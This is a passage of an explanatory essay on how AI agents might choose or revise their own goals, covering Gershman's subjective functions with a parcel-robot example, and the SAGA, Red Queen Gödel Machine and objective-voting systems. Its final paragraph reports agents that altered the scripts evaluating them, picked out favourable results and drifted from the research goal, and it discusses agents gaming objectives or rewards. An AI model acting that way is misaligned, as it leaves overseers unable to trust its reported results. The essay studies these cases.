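Deutsch also makes the factual claim that forcing a mind's creativity into a single channel makes it worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is prehistory, when he thinks cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nothing improved for hundreds of thousands of years. This account is speculative, and the cultures he describes suppressed any new behaviour, including better ways of doing what people already wanted to do. A machine with a fixed goal would have every reason to adopt better ways of achieving that goal.

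### Who chooses the rule for choosing?

Suppose the designer lets the parcel robot pick its own job each morning. The robot needs some way to pick. If its rule is to take the job it will learn most from, then learning looks like its final goal and the jobs look like sub-goals. If the robot can also change that rule, it needs a way to tell whether another rule would be better. The same problem recurs at each level until the robot reaches a rule it can't revise or makes a change for no reason.

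People may avoid an endless regress, in which each value has to be judged by a higher one, by judging each value against their others. Any value can then change, but not all of them at once. A machine could do the same, although its procedure for comparing values would itself be a rule that came from its designers or some other source.

Even if some rule always remains, it may do little to determine which goals the system chooses. Suppose the robot has eight possible jobs and the rule only excludes the two it has already mastered. Choosing one job out of eight takes log₂(8) = 3 bits of selection, and the rule supplies log₂(8/6), or about 0.4. The other 2.6 bits must come from something else, such as the robot's experience or chance. Knowing the rule would therefore hardly help anyone predict what the robot will do, even if one calls the rule its real goal. The rule also offers little protection,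 since it would not exclude a dangerous job among the remaining six.

### A rule that depends on who applies it

A fixed rule can also favour different goals as the agent changes. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) describes this with a two-level decision problem. On the lower level, the agent tries to reach a goal, which is a particular situation, and gets a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. On the upper level, the agent chooses its goal. A subjective function scores each choice based on the agent's internal state as well as the outside world.

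Gershman's main example is expected prediction error, which is roughly how pleasantly surprised the agent can expect to be. Let V̂ be the agent's estimate of the discounted reward it will get from a situation. Its surprise after each move is

δ = reward + γV̂(next situation) − V̂(present situation)

where γ is the discount factor. When the agent adds up its discounted surprises, the estimates in between cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping. With the estimates held fixed, this leaves

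U = V − V̂

where V is the reward the agent can really expect from its starting point and V̂ is its estimate there. As in shaping, the term left over makes no difference to which strategy is best once the agent has picked a goal. But V̂ varies from goal to goal, so it does affect which goal the agent picks.

For the parcel robot, let γ be 0.9 and let each attempt end when the robot arrives, so that arriving after n steps is worth 0.9ⁿ:

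| Goal | Steps needed | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Far door | 5 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Shelf, through the window | 6 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Ceiling | impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses by U, so it starts with the shelf. If it chose the goal with the highest V, it would go to the near door every time. As it learns the route to the shelf, that goal's V̂ rises to 0.53 and its U falls to zero, so the robot turns to the far door. Once it has mastered that too, it has nothing left to learn. Gershman also offers a version that gives some weight to V, so that an agent in this position prefers the more valuable goals.

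The robot has no access to V, so it can't simply correct its estimates. It has to predict which goals will turn out better than its current estimates suggest. Gershman says the framework isn't yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm.

He also considers whether an agent could cheat. If it made every situation rewarding, its estimates would adjust and the surprises would stop. It could keep surprising itself by learning slowly, but it would then get less reward, which counts against it in the weighted version.

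Some of the psychological evidence he cites fits the idea that people choose goals partly for what they can learn. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds had to fetch a pencil from a wall. Most of those told only to get a pencil took one within easy reach, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump for a high one. Jumping is consistent with seeking surprise, but the children may just have found it more fun.

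The formula doesn't end the regress, because V − V̂ is the same rule before and after the robot changes its goal. Gershman points out that anyone can rewrite the two levels as one ordinary decision problem by including the agent's internal state in the description of the situation. Still, the robot's designer needn't have thought of any particular goal, and two robots with the same rule but different experience would choose differently. As in novelty search, what scores highest keeps changing.

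### Machines that write objectives

Scientists often realize which objectives they should have set only after seeing the results. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that automates part of the work of revising objectives. An inner loop searches for designs that score well. In an outer loop, language models examine the results, propose new objectives and turn them into scoring programs for the next round. Scientists can take part in the outer loop or let it run by itself.

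In one test, SAGA designed antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*. People set the main objectives, high potency and low toxicity, told it to avoid the structures of existing drugs, and chose the measures for judging the final candidates. Running by itself, SAGA found that many high-scoring molecules contained chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly. It added an objective for stability and another for resemblance to real drugs. The inner loop alone, with the original objectives, produced molecules that looked potent but were much less like drugs.

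Du and colleagues then made SAGA's top 28 compounds. Four of them stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth at a fairly high concentration when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria easier to penetrate. Only one of the four showed minimal toxicity to two types of human cell at its effective dose, and it still needs to be more potent. In a separate test, SAGA designed three small antibody-like proteins that bind to PD-L1, a target in cancer treatment.

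These are real laboratory results, but all 28 compounds came from the full system, so the results don't show how many a fixed objective would have found. The new objectives were also sub-goals. SAGA identified more of what a good antibiotic requires, but it could not reject the goal of making antibiotics.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator change as well. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Practical versions replace the proof with tests. In this paper's version, AI agents edit the code of both the agents that do a task and the agents that judge their work.

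In each stage of the search, one evaluator scores all the work while the system tests possible replacements on a fixed set of examples with known answers. If a replacement does better than the current evaluator, the system uses it in the next stage and erases every score that depended on the old one. People still choose the known answers, such as real decisions to accept or reject scientific papers and human marks for Olympiad proofs. The final tests and the program that runs the search also stay fixed.

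One search for better coding agents used an AI code reviewer that changed during the search. Its best agent passed 82.1% of the final tests on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks. A similar search with fixed evaluation reached 75.0% using the same model at the same low reasoning effort. The agents in both searches could learn from the benchmark's own tests, so the AI reviewer supplemented a score that was already reliable.

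The results are harder to interpret where no such score exists. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers written by the best new agent, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluation search. But one of the four accepted 5% of the new agent's papers and another accepted 86%, and no human reviewed any of them. In proof writing, the best new agent averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by hand. But the new agent earned full marks less often, and its lead disappeared when Iacob and colleagues left their own grader off the panel.

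They recognise that the known answers may limit how good an evaluator can become. To try to get past that limit, they rewarded new paper reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. This produced a reviewer that was about equally strict with human and AI authors, but somewhat less accurate. Humans also chose this extra reward, which treats each of those acceptances as a mistake.

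Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, meet the regress as an engineering problem. They point out that an objective for choosing objectives only moves the difficulty up a level, since a system can game that one too. Their answer is a vote. A language model writes many objectives, each objective ranks all the designs found so far, and the system combines the rankings. An objective gets more weight if it tends to agree with the others and if it is recent:

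weight before rescaling = median agreement × 0.9^(age in rounds)

An objective that is three rounds old and has a median agreement of 0.8 gets a weight of about 0.58, while a new one with a median agreement of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. If the median agreement is negative, the weight is zero. A separate agent running on the same language model can then raise or lower the weights.

They used this to design programs for a standard type of logic puzzle, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy thousands of conditions at once. On puzzles with 2,560 variables, the leading program needed a median of about 655,000 steps. The tuned version of the program they started from had solved fewer than half the puzzles after 25 million steps, so its median was more than 38 times as high.

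People had set the research goal, each agent's role and the limits on what it could change. They also chose the final measure, called reach, which is the largest tested puzzle size at which a program solves more than half of 100 puzzles within a set budget. With this measure, Zhang and colleagues compared changing objectives with one that an expert had fixed in advance:

| Objective guiding the search | Final reach (variables) |
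|---|---|
| Changing objectives, combined by vote | 1,280 |
| The same, without the agent that adjusts the weights | 905 |
| Fixed expert objective, first run | 2,560 |
| Fixed expert objective, second run | 640 |

The fixed objective produced both the best and the worst run here, and the best run also found the fastest program. There were too few runs to show which approach is better on average. The fixed objective did have a clear weakness, since it ranked one program second out of 414 based on small puzzles, although nobody had tested that program on more than 320 variables. The vote ranked it 172nd. But voting can also fail, because a majority of objectives that share the same mistake will outvote a better one, and the same language model wrote most of the objectives here.

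Zhang and colleagues kept the human limits because, in preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, some agents drifted away from the research goal, altered the scripts that evaluated them or picked out favourable results. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, or whether the drifting agents had adopted new goals or lost track of the old one.
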